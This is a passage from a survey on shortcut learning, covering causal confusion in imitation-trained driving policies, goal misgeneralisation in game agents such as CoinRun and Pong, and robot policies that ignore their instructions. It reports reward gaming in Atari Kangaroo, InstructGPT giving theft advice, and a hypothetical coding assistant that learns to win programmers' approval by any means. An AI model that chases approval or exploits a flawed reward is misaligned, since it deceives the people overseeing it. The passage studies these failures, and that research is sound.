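The spreads are wide, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. The pattern fits causal confusion, but the experiment did not rule out other ways that past positions might hurt performance.

### Finding the causes by intervention

De Haan and colleagues' remedy first trains many policies in one network. Let $X$ be a list of $n$ inputs and $G$ a list of $n$ ones and zeros that says which of them the policy may use. For each $G$, the network $f$ gives the policy

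$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists item by item, which sets the forbidden inputs to zero. Training draws a new $G$ at random each time, so the finished network can act on any selection of inputs.

The second step finds the right selection. One version runs the policy in the environment with different selections and records the total reward of each attempt. A selection that includes the brake light but leaves out pedestrians would soon do badly. Thirty inputs allow about a billion selections, so the method fits a linear model with one weight per input and concentrates on selections that the model predicts will do well. In the other version, an expert labels the situations in which the policy's actions differ most between selections.

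On MountainCar and Hopper, the version with rewards found the true causes and came close to the unconfused policy after tens of attempts. The version with expert labels also beat DAgger while using far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach a similar reward.

Images were harder, because a single pixel is not a meaningful cause. The team first trained a separate network to compress each Atari frame into 30 or 50 numbers, ideally one for each independent aspect of the scene. The compression itself reduced performance somewhat. Intervention removed the harm from the added number in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, but querying the expert did not work for the Atari games. The team had also added the distractions itself, and nobody had yet shown that the method could find the causes in real traffic.

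### Cars that stop and do not restart

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues found causal confusion in a more realistic setting. They used the CARLA driving simulator and a network that receives one camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left". The expert was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. Their benchmark, NoCrash, counts a drive as successful if the car reaches its goal in time without a significant collision.

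The trained cars often stopped and never moved again, a failure that Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and makes ten decisions a second. Of these 300 decisions, 299 are to stay put, so a policy that never accelerates from a standstill is wrong only once. When this policy drives, each decision to stay keeps the speed at zero, which leads it to stay again.

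More recordings may not help, since cars spend the same proportion of time waiting in them. Codevilla and colleagues compared networks trained on 10 and 100 hours of driving. The timeouts in the table include runs in which the car stopped and never started moving again.

| Test conditions | Traffic | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeout, 10 hours | Timeout, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
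| Training town and weather | None | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Training town and weather | Regular | 83.3% | 87.3% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| New town, training weather | None | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town, training weather | Regular | 49.7% | 49.0% | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| New town and weather | None | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |
| New town and weather | Regular | 56.7% | 42.7% | 6.0% | 28.0% |

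The harm is concentrated in the last two rows, where both the town and the weather were new. Red-light running followed a similar pattern. With more data, the share of lights the car crossed on red fell from 47% to 27% in the training conditions but rose from 64% to 78% in the new town and weather.

All 100 hours of driving data came from one simulated town with 2.9 km of road, so the extra hours added little variety. The networks in the table also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Without pretraining, networks trained on 100 hours had the highest success rates, though these were still lower than those of pretrained networks trained on less data. The results therefore don't show that more data generally makes cars drive worse.

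The team partly fixed the inertia problem by training the network to choose an action and also predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages the network to extract visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space and traffic lights. In the new town and weather with empty streets, the success rate was 90% with speed prediction and 66% without it. Some cars still failed to restart.

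The random seed mattered too, as it did for the fifty image classifiers. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network 12 times and estimated that the success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42%. Pretraining reduced this only to 38%, although on empty streets it reduced the variation from 23% to 4%. Two networks that differed only in their seeds also failed differently. One tended to drive into other vehicles, while the other often stopped when there was no danger.

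### End-to-end driving against staged perception

Despite these failures, Codevilla and colleagues argue for end-to-end driving. They point out that hand-chosen steps leave out information and that perception software makes errors. If it misses a pedestrian, the planning software cannot recover that information.

In a new town with new weather, the end-to-end network completed more drives than two learned systems that have hand-chosen intermediate steps. One of these systems estimates quantities such as the distance to the car ahead, and the other also learns to label the parts of an image as road, vehicle and so on. On empty streets, the first completed 25% of drives and the second 57%, compared with 90% for the end-to-end network. In regular traffic, the figures were 14% and 32%, compared with 56%.

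They argue that a staged system can represent a traffic light explicitly, so it need not infer from its own speed whether to go. An end-to-end network trained only on demonstrations lacks this protection. The end-to-end network also completed only 24% of drives in dense traffic under the new conditions, though the staged systems completed even fewer. Both staged systems were research prototypes from 2018, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a mature industrial pipeline would perform.

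### Good scores with no view of the road

Developers may not notice causal confusion if they test on recordings. In these open-loop tests, the policy proposes an action for each recorded moment, but the recording continues with whatever the human driver did, so the tests cannot show compounding errors or a car that never restarts. In a closed-loop test, the policy's action changes what happens next.

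Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, showed how misleading open-loop scores can be on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that received the car's speed, acceleration, heading and a driving command but no camera images, and compared it with UniAD and VAD, two much more complex end-to-end systems that use cameras. The distance error is the average gap between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds.

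| Planner | Inputs | Distance error | Collisions with objects | Collisions with road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep straight at current speed | Own motion | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | Own motion | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Cameras | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Cameras | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

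The network without cameras was about as good as the best systems on the two usual measures, distance error and collisions with objects. This is partly because 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough. The car's motion also results from the driver's recent decisions, so it reveals much of what the driver was about to do.

Li and colleagues added the measure in the last column because the usual ones hardly penalised a path that left the road. UniAD with cameras alone did better than Ego-MLP on this measure, although UniAD's distance error was almost three times as large.

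A complex system can take the same shortcut. When Li and colleagues replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, its perception failed completely but its planned paths got only slightly worse. When they changed the speed input to 100 metres per second, the planned paths became wildly impractical. Both experiments directly tested what the planner relied on, like the experiment that swapped markers on X-rays.

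Codevilla and colleagues included the car's speed in the inputs because a network cannot determine from a single image whether to speed up or slow down, so removing the speed is not an obvious solution.

### Hiding past motion and adding mistakes

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) addresses both problems in a system for Waymo, a driverless-car company. The system is only partly end-to-end, because separate perception software gives it a map seen from above, with other vehicles drawn as boxes, and a separate controller turns its planned path into steering and braking. Even with these aids and 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving, pure imitation was not enough. On a narrow street, for example, the car would get stuck behind a parked vehicle or hit it.

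The network's inputs included a trail of the car's past positions. A network can learn to rely on this trail and stop at a stop sign only when the car is already slowing down. Bansal and colleagues therefore hid the past positions in half of the training examples, so that the network had to learn to stop based on other inputs.

They also added simulated driving mistakes to the training data. They moved the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees and drew a smooth path back to the original route. These examples counted a tenth as much as real ones, so that the network would learn to recover without learning to swerve. Extra loss terms penalised collisions and leaving the road. The finished system drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights.

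Unlike DAgger, this approach needs no expert on call, but it benefits from the staged design because moving a box on a map is easier than working out what a camera would have seen had the car been elsewhere. The approach also depends on the developers' guesses about which cues to hide and which mistakes to add. Codevilla and colleagues' recordings already contained corrections after artificial steering errors, but their cars still failed to restart because practice at correcting the steering does not teach a car when to move off.

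In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, hiding inputs at random helped on MountainCar and Hopper, but less than intervention did. It helped in only one of the three Atari games.

A car that accelerates more readily will get stuck less often but may hit other cars more often, as Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*. Their system compresses an overhead view into 128 numbers, then keeps those whose past values help to predict the car's speed, which left only two. They report over 75% fewer drives that ended with the car stuck and over 30% fewer collisions than earlier methods in CARLA. However, this selection method finds true causes only if the data include everything that influences the speed. The MountainCar results show how a similar passive test can fail.

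### Training and testing in closed loop

Letting the policy act during training addresses the problem more directly. A policy that waits for the brake light before braking will soon crash in a simulator, and the penalty will discourage that rule. De Haan and colleagues found evidence for this with GAIL, a method that lets a policy act and rewards it for behaviour that is hard to distinguish from the expert's. On Hopper, access to the previous action did not significantly affect GAIL's performance. But GAIL needed about 1,500 attempts to match the performance their intervention method reached in tens of attempts, and it did no better than chance on the Atari games. Simulated traffic also has to respond realistically, or the policy may learn shortcuts that work only in the simulator.

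Researchers still treat causal confusion as an open problem. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, call it the most important reason end-to-end systems do well on recordings but much worse in closed-loop tests. They attribute it to the labels as well as the inputs. A human driver's path varies with driving style and small control errors, and a network fitted to these variations may associate them with irrelevant features of the scene.

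Their system still learns from human driving, but it replaces much of the recorded path with the centre line of the lane the driver chose. It also learns to keep clear of where it expects other vehicles to be. On Bench2Drive, a demanding closed-loop benchmark, it achieved a mean success rate of 48.64%, well above earlier methods. Engineers decided that lanes and other vehicles should guide the plan, which partly restores the hand-chosen structure that end-to-end training was supposed to make unnecessary.

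Benchmark results, such as a success rate below 50% on a set of difficult situations, cannot provide a failure rate for commercial cars on public roads. Those cars may also use different sensors, safety software and training methods.

### Whether more passive data can cure causal confusion

Some AI safety researchers argue that no amount of passive data can fix causal confusion. Standard training estimates how often each action follows each observation in the data. If the observation leaves out a cause of the action, this frequency depends on the mix of situations in which people collected the data. A larger dataset with the same mix only gives a more precise estimate of the same frequency.

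Suppose a car is waiting at a red light that is above its camera's field of view, and its driving policy makes ten decisions per second. In a city with 30-second waits, human drivers move off in one of every 300 decisions made while stopped, and in a city with 10-second waits, in one of every 100. A policy trained on equal numbers of stops from both cities learns a rate of one in 200, which is wrong for both. If the policy then stops by mistake at a green light, it should move off at once, but if it always takes the most probable action, which is to stay stopped, it will never move. The recordings contain no mistaken stops of this kind, and more recordings of good drivers would not add any.

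There are several replies:

- The missing cause may leave other traces. A larger network with a longer view of the scene could infer from crossing traffic that the light is red. The argument is weaker the more the sensors record, and it doesn't apply if the observation contains every cause and the data show what happens when the causes and the misleading cues come apart.
- Better prediction may itself favour the true causes. A brake-light rule has to treat the start of each braking as an exception, while a rule based on pedestrians explains it. A network under pressure to predict every decision might therefore drop the shortcut as data and model size increase. The Waterbirds experiments show that this is not guaranteed, because networks there fitted all the exceptions and kept the shortcut.
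- Written text contains a great deal about causes, including the results of other people's experiments. A model trained on it could learn that dashboard lights do not make drivers brake, much as people learn science from books. Whether it would use this knowledge when it drives is a separate matter, and some robot policies built on language models ignore even their instructions.
- A system need not learn from passive data alone. It could learn most of what it needs from recordings and correct the rest with a little practice. De Haan and colleagues' results on simple tasks, where tens of attempts were enough, support this. But practice that consists only of more standard training on new recordings could replace one misleading cue with another.

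The argument is sound when an important cause is hidden and the policy's actions change how that cause relates to what the policy observes. It does not establish how often this happens with modern sensors, or how much practice a well-trained policy would need to correct the problem. Codevilla and colleagues' comparison of 10 and 100 hours of data cannot answer these questions either, because the extra data came from the same small town and added little variety.

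## Game agents that learn a different goal from the one rewarded

A policy trained by behaviour cloning copies an expert's actions, so it can pick up the wrong reason for them. In reinforcement learning there is no expert to copy. The system, called an agent, tries actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The aim is a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

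$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ and ending up in $s_{t+1}$, and $\gamma$, just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less.

This discourages some shortcuts, such as braking only when the brake light is on. But $J$ depends only on situations that come up in training. If two reward functions agree in all of those situations, training on either has the same effect, and the agent may later act as if it had been trained on the wrong one.

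### A coin that never moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such a case from CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns 10, the only reward in the game. The team used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a network on the screen's pixels for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. In every level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

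The large number of levels keeps an agent from memorising routes, and this agent learned to play well. But when the team moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. Agents trained from other random seeds behaved the same way.

Longer practice on the same levels could not have corrected this. A driving policy can brake while the light is off and see what happens. In CoinRun, though, every training level had its only coin at the end, so nothing the agent tried could distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". Going right also seems to have been easier to learn, as the digit was in the joined images.

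### The right reward and the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent trained on a reward $R$ still acts capably in a new environment, but it gets little reward because it appears to pursue a different reward, $R'$.

A badly written reward causes a different problem. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report that agents tend to stay there and punch. These agents score well on the reward they were given, unlike the CoinRun agent, which scores badly even though its reward was correct. An extra reward for getting closer to the joey fixed the behaviour in Kangaroo. Doubling the reward for the coin in CoinRun would achieve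 nothing, because running to the end of a training level would earn the doubled reward too.

Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a plain breakdown, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. Langosco and colleagues make this distinction precise by comparing two explanations of a path $\tau$ through the environment. Either an agent is pursuing some reward function, or a "device" is following fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it. The first explanation gives the path the probability

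$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $\eta(R)$ is the probability assigned to each reward function in advance. A similar sum over devices gives $p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it gets little reward in the new environment but its paths there are, on average, more probable under the first explanation.

The team calculated both sums for paths on a 20-by-20 grid, where the task was to reach a goal square. In the first two columns of figures, a lower number means a better fit.

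| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agent}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{device}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, path leads to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old place | 14.1 | 30.0 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition sorts these paths correctly, but the researchers had written the rules that generated those paths. The sums the definition requires are usually too hard to compute for a trained network in a large game.

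An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that stops working. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training, an expert bot often showed it the right order. When the team replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing reward, even though its inputs included the rewards it was getting. It did far worse than a random policy. When the team instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent just got stuck, which did less harm. Nobody had designed the environment to produce the failure.

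### Coins collected in passing

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it fairly often, because the coin may lie in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that only moved right, sometimes jumping. With so many levels, chance is unlikely to explain the 3.63-point difference, but the trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, which may explain it. On one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

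The baseline plays badly, so we can't use it to estimate how a skilled agent that could not see the coin would score. Shah and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with a different algorithm and a network that had a memory, then made the coin invisible. The agents earned nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it acted as though the coin were invisible. Their agents missed it less often, even when every training coin had been at the end of the level. Those agents may have been slightly drawn to the coin, but the invisible-coin test gives more direct evidence because it changes only whether the coin can be seen.

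Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined whether a CoinRun agent represents the coin internally. They let the agent hand control to a second agent, which had been trained with randomly placed coins. When the first agent was set to hand over control whenever its next action was uncertain, it did so mostly at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin.

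They then trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to hand over control. The one that received the screen image handed over 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other received only the first agent's internal features, the numbers from which that agent's network computes an action. It handed over 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins lay. This suggests that the features contained no information about the coin.

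The evidence is indirect, because training may fail to find information that the features contain. Training a simple classifier to detect the coin from the same features would be a better test. If the result holds, retraining only the last layer, as with the bird classifiers, would not help here.

### Whether "goal" is the right word

If the agent has no internal representation of the coin, it did not compare the coin with the end of the level and prefer the end. Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent did not have a single goal. PPO trains two parts of a network together, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that guides the actor's learning by estimating how much reward to expect. On 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

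The team then replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed it would have stayed there. The actor reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. It therefore behaved as if its goal was to go right, even though the critic's estimates matched a goal of getting to the wall.

Shah and colleagues define a goal by behaviour alone. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, even if the model has no internal representation of the goal and no desire to reach it. This definition avoids claims about the agent's mind, but it is very broad. They also apply it to the pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital. Detecting the hospital would then be the classifiers' "goal", though calling it that adds nothing to calling it a shortcut.

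Attributing a goal to an agent is more useful when its behaviour takes many steps and adapts to obstacles. Knowing that the CoinRun actor goes right lets us predict where it will end up on a level it has never seen. The same holds for some of the team's other agents. One learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Another was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it earned reward for using the keys to open chests. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. These behaviours do not show what the networks represent.

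### How much variety the training levels need

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often, and placing it randomly in more levels reduced misses further.

The incentive to change was small. If 2% of levels have randomly placed coins and an agent running to the end misses 40% of them, about as many as in Armstrong's replication, it loses 0.8% of the available reward. A similar share of exceptions did not stop the bird classifiers from relying on the background. The difference may be that 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, and a separate route through each is harder to memorise than 56 photographs. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on these agents.

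Shah and colleagues got a similar result by training agents with coins only in the rightmost 20% of each level. These agents then went for coins anywhere in the level. The test covered ten random seeds with 1,000 games each.

A maze game required more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues first trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. The agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always earned the reward. It is therefore hard to predict how much variety is enough.

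It is also hard to say which kind of variation training needs. CoinRun's 100,000 levels differed in nearly everything except the coin's position. In another game from Shah and colleagues, the problem was the length of the training games. Agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step games, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step games fixed this. The short games contained evidence against the wrong goal, since apples earned reward and shields never did, but an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in them.

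Another approach is to identify the different goals that fit the training levels, then decide which the agent should pursue. Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm called ACE to compare the training levels with 50 new ones for which it received no rewards. ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. After a person picked the coin reward and the agent trained for 100,000 more steps, it got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards got it in 65.42%. These figures need independent confirmation, because ACE is a proprietary product of the lead author's company and the paper tests it on one game.

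Asking for help improved the agent's results in every version Trinh and colleagues tried. But asking at random moments worked better than asking when the agent was unsure of its action, probably because some random requests came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

### Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle

Researchers created the misleading cue in CoinRun, but one already existed in Pong. The opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball, and Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation of over 99% between the vertical positions of the two. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by watching the opponent's instead of the ball.

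Researchers studied Pong agents that turn the screen into a list of objects and choose actions with a decision tree that a person can read. The tree showed that the agent compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable cue. Saliency maps did not expose this problem in ordinary deep networks, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play.

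A person had to read the tree and recognise the problem, but the readable design made the repair simple. The team removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden.

Pong clearly shows a shortcut, but it is a doubtful example of goal misgeneralisation. The original agents' goal could be described as matching the opponent's height, but it is at least as natural to say that they had the right goal, returning the ball, and a bad way of locating it. Unlike the CoinRun agent, they also stop playing competently when the cue fails.

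### Worse scores on easier games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar failures across Atari games. Their software, HackAtari, changes a game by editing its memory while it runs. Most of the changes make the game easier or should make no difference. The agents were trained only on the original games. The table gives typical scores for two algorithms, PPO and IMPALA.

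| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 301 | 9 | 281 | 0 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
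| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 11,514 | 8,252 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the PPO agent went from winning easily to losing badly. DQN, an older algorithm, fell from 19 to −15. IMPALA's Pong score hardly fell, but its performance dropped by more than half on 10 of the 15 games in the main comparison. The other algorithms did even worse.

About 130 people, not selected for skill at video games, each played one game. They practised on the original version for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the changed version for another 15. Average scores were higher on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games and lower in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man.

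This comparison somewhat favours the people. They could keep learning during the changed game, while the agents' weights stayed fixed, and they had more practice before they reached it. They also already knew what a stationary car is. Still, these advantages don't explain why an agent that could dodge moving cars would fail to cross a road where nothing moves.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The Pong result supports this well, because the change targets one suspected cue. Other drops in performance have several possible explanations. The network may not recognise a boxer that changes colour, which would be a failure of perception. In Kangaroo, the change removed the monkeys, which agents had learned to punch as a major source of points. That failure is partly due to the badly written reward.

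Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels also failed. Colour changes barely affected them, but most changes to the gameplay caused large drops. The decision-tree agents did best, losing less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Learning directly from pixels therefore explains only some of the failures. For example, the opponent's paddle predicts the ball's height whether a network finds the paddle in the pixels or an engineer supplies its position.

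### Language models

Shah and colleagues also give two examples from language models, both from 2022 or earlier. In one, they showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten dialogues in which the model asks the user for two unknown values and then evaluates an expression such as $j + o - 6$. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate $6 + 2$, it tended to ask "What's 6?" before answering. It behaved as if the task were to ask at least one question first, which fits all ten examples. The failure is clear but minor, and it came from examples in a prompt, not from a reward.

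The second example, InstructGPT, is closer to an agent trained on reward. OpenAI fine-tuned it on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps its training included few harmful requests, so the goals "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer if the request is harmless" earned the same reward. But during training, the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first, and they may have rewarded answers like this one. In that case, the reward was wrong and the model learned the goal it was rewarded for. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such requests were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

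The same difficulty applies to any language-model agent that does something its developers did not want. Calling it goal misgeneralisation requires knowing how training rewarded that kind of behaviour, which outsiders can rarely check. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding assistant trained on whether programmers accept its changes. For a long time, writing useful code would be the best way to get changes accepted, so the developers could not tell from its work whether it had learned to write useful code or to win approval by any means. Shah and colleagues go on to describe a disaster, though they consider its details quite implausible.

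## Robot arms that ignore their instructions

The driving policies and the CoinRun agents learned from data that lacked important kinds of variation. Robot arms offer a test of whether broader training prevents such failures. The newest robot-arm policies start from networks pretrained on images and text from the web, and many also learn from large collections of robot recordings from different laboratories. These policies still take shortcuts. Some carry out the task they associate with a scene even when someone asks for a different one. Others attempt the requested task but move to where the object was in training, even though it is no longer there.

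### How the policies are built

A vision-language-action policy, or VLA, maps camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. Developers usually build it on a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, hoping the robot will inherit the model's ability to find a named object in a picture. The preprint *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of adding movement. The vision-language model can predict movements itself, as if they were words, or a second network, called the action expert, can use the model's internal features to produce continuous movements, which suits fine manipulation better. The action expert normally starts from random weights.

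π0 and π0.5, two widely used policies from the company Physical Intelligence, have an action expert that works by flow matching. It starts from random numbers $A$ for the next few movements and improves them in small steps. At each step the network predicts a velocity $v$ from the images, the instruction and the current $A$, then replaces $A$ with $A + \delta v$, where $\delta$ is the step size. The robot carries out some of the resulting movements, takes new pictures and starts again.

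These policies learn by behaviour cloning, so their errors can also compound. Developers first pretrain a policy on a large mixture of robot recordings, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the tasks they need. In most of the real-robot tests below, they fine-tuned on 20 to 100 demonstrations per task.

### Familiar tasks with one thing changed

LIBERO, a popular simulation benchmark, has four suites of ten tasks with 50 demonstrations each. Its tests use the same tasks, objects and instructions as the demonstrations. LIBERO-PRO modifies these tests by either swapping the requested object with another one in the scene or asking for a different object in the same scene. In the preprint *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often six released policies still succeeded after these changes.

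| Policy | Original LIBERO | Requested object moved | Different object requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| SmolVLA | 87.3% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| TurboVLA | 97.7% | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 11.2% | 27.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 7.5% | 24.7% |
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 31.7% | 29.6% |

The original scores are averages over four suites and the others are averages over three, and most of the original scores come from the policies' developers. Neither difference could account for drops of this size.

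If a scene in the demonstrations nearly always comes with one task, a policy can recognise the scene and repeat that task without using the instruction. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which policies often kept much of their success on the original LIBERO scenes even when given no instruction.

The exact rates vary between laboratories. Xu and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time in each suite when they asked for a different object, far below the 29.6% in the table. They also report 0% for OpenVLA and π0 on both kinds of change. Both groups found large drops, but because their results disagree, small differences between policies may not be meaningful.

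### How little a policy loses by ignoring language

Xu and colleagues use information theory to explain why training does so little to discourage this. Let $x$ be the image, $c$ the instruction (or command) and $a$ the demonstrated action. The entropy $H(a \mid x)$ is the average uncertainty about the action that remains after seeing the image, and $H(a \mid x, c)$ is what remains after reading the instruction too. These are the lowest losses that a vision-only policy and a full policy can reach. Their difference is

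$$H(a \mid x) - H(a \mid x, c) = H(c \mid x) - H(c \mid x, a) \le H(c \mid x).$$

A policy that ignores language therefore loses at most the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene.

Suppose that "pick up the bowl" accompanies a scene in 98 of 100 demonstrations and "push the bowl" in the other two. The remaining uncertainty is

$$0.98\log_2\frac{1}{0.98} + 0.02\log_2\frac{1}{0.02} \approx 0.14 \text{ bits},$$

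compared with 1 bit if the two instructions were equally common. A policy that always picked up the bowl would do the right thing in 98% of held-out demonstrations, and would fail every time someone asked it to push.

Training may reward the use of language even less, because it averages the loss over all the frames of a recording. Once the arm is clearly moving to grasp or to push, the task can be inferred from the image alone. If that happens a tenth of the way through, the average uncertainty about the task is about 0.014 bits per frame.

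The inequality limits the benefit of using language, but it doesn't prove that a policy will ignore language. To argue that it will, Xu and colleagues rely on the idea that a vision-only rule is simpler and that gradient descent favours it. This is plausible given the evidence for simplicity bias, but most of that evidence comes from much smaller networks.

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, extends the argument beyond language. Let $d$ be a decision, $s$ a convenient cue and $e$ the evidence that should settle the decision. The conditional mutual information $I(d; e \mid s)$ measures how much the evidence adds about the decision once the cue is known. It can be close to zero for two reasons. The cue and the evidence may always agree, as when the bowl is only ever picked up and the box is only ever pushed. Or the decision may never vary. In successful demonstrations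 the arm always lifts after the gripper closes, so a policy may lift even when the gripper has closed on nothing. More demonstrations of the same kind don't change either situation.

### Why merging datasets can create shortcuts

A large mixture of data should help if it shows many tasks in many settings. The best-known mixture, Open X-Embodiment, has over a million recordings, but it merges collections that different laboratories made with their own robots, cameras and tasks. A model can therefore identify the collection from the camera angle and use it to narrow down the task, much as the source of an X-ray could be used to predict the diagnosis.

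In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, a 2025 conference paper, Xing, Luo and colleagues tested three policies trained on this mixture. In a simulator, they told each policy to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one collection. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task found only in another collection.

#### Measuring diversity and fragmentation

The team converted the first image of each recording into a list of numbers of fixed length, using pretrained vision networks. For two random images from one collection, with features $u$ and $u'$, they defined

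$$\text{diversity} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\lVert u-u'\rVert^2}\big]},$$

where $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. Disparity applies the same formula to pairs of images from different collections. A fragmented dataset has low diversity within its collections and high disparity between them.

All 27 collections examined had much lower diversity than ordinary image datasets. Most had fewer than ten tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks overlapped between collections. Even DROID, a newer collection designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower than the image datasets. However, the diversity score uses an exponential, which exaggerates such gaps. With $t=20$, doubling a typical squared distance from 0.3 to 0.6 multiplies the score by about 400.

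#### What diversity and overlap can do

Suppose two equally large collections have no camera viewpoints or object positions in common, and that within each collection viewpoint and position are independent. Let $z$ be the viewpoint and $p$ the position. Xing and colleagues prove that their normalised mutual information, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other, is

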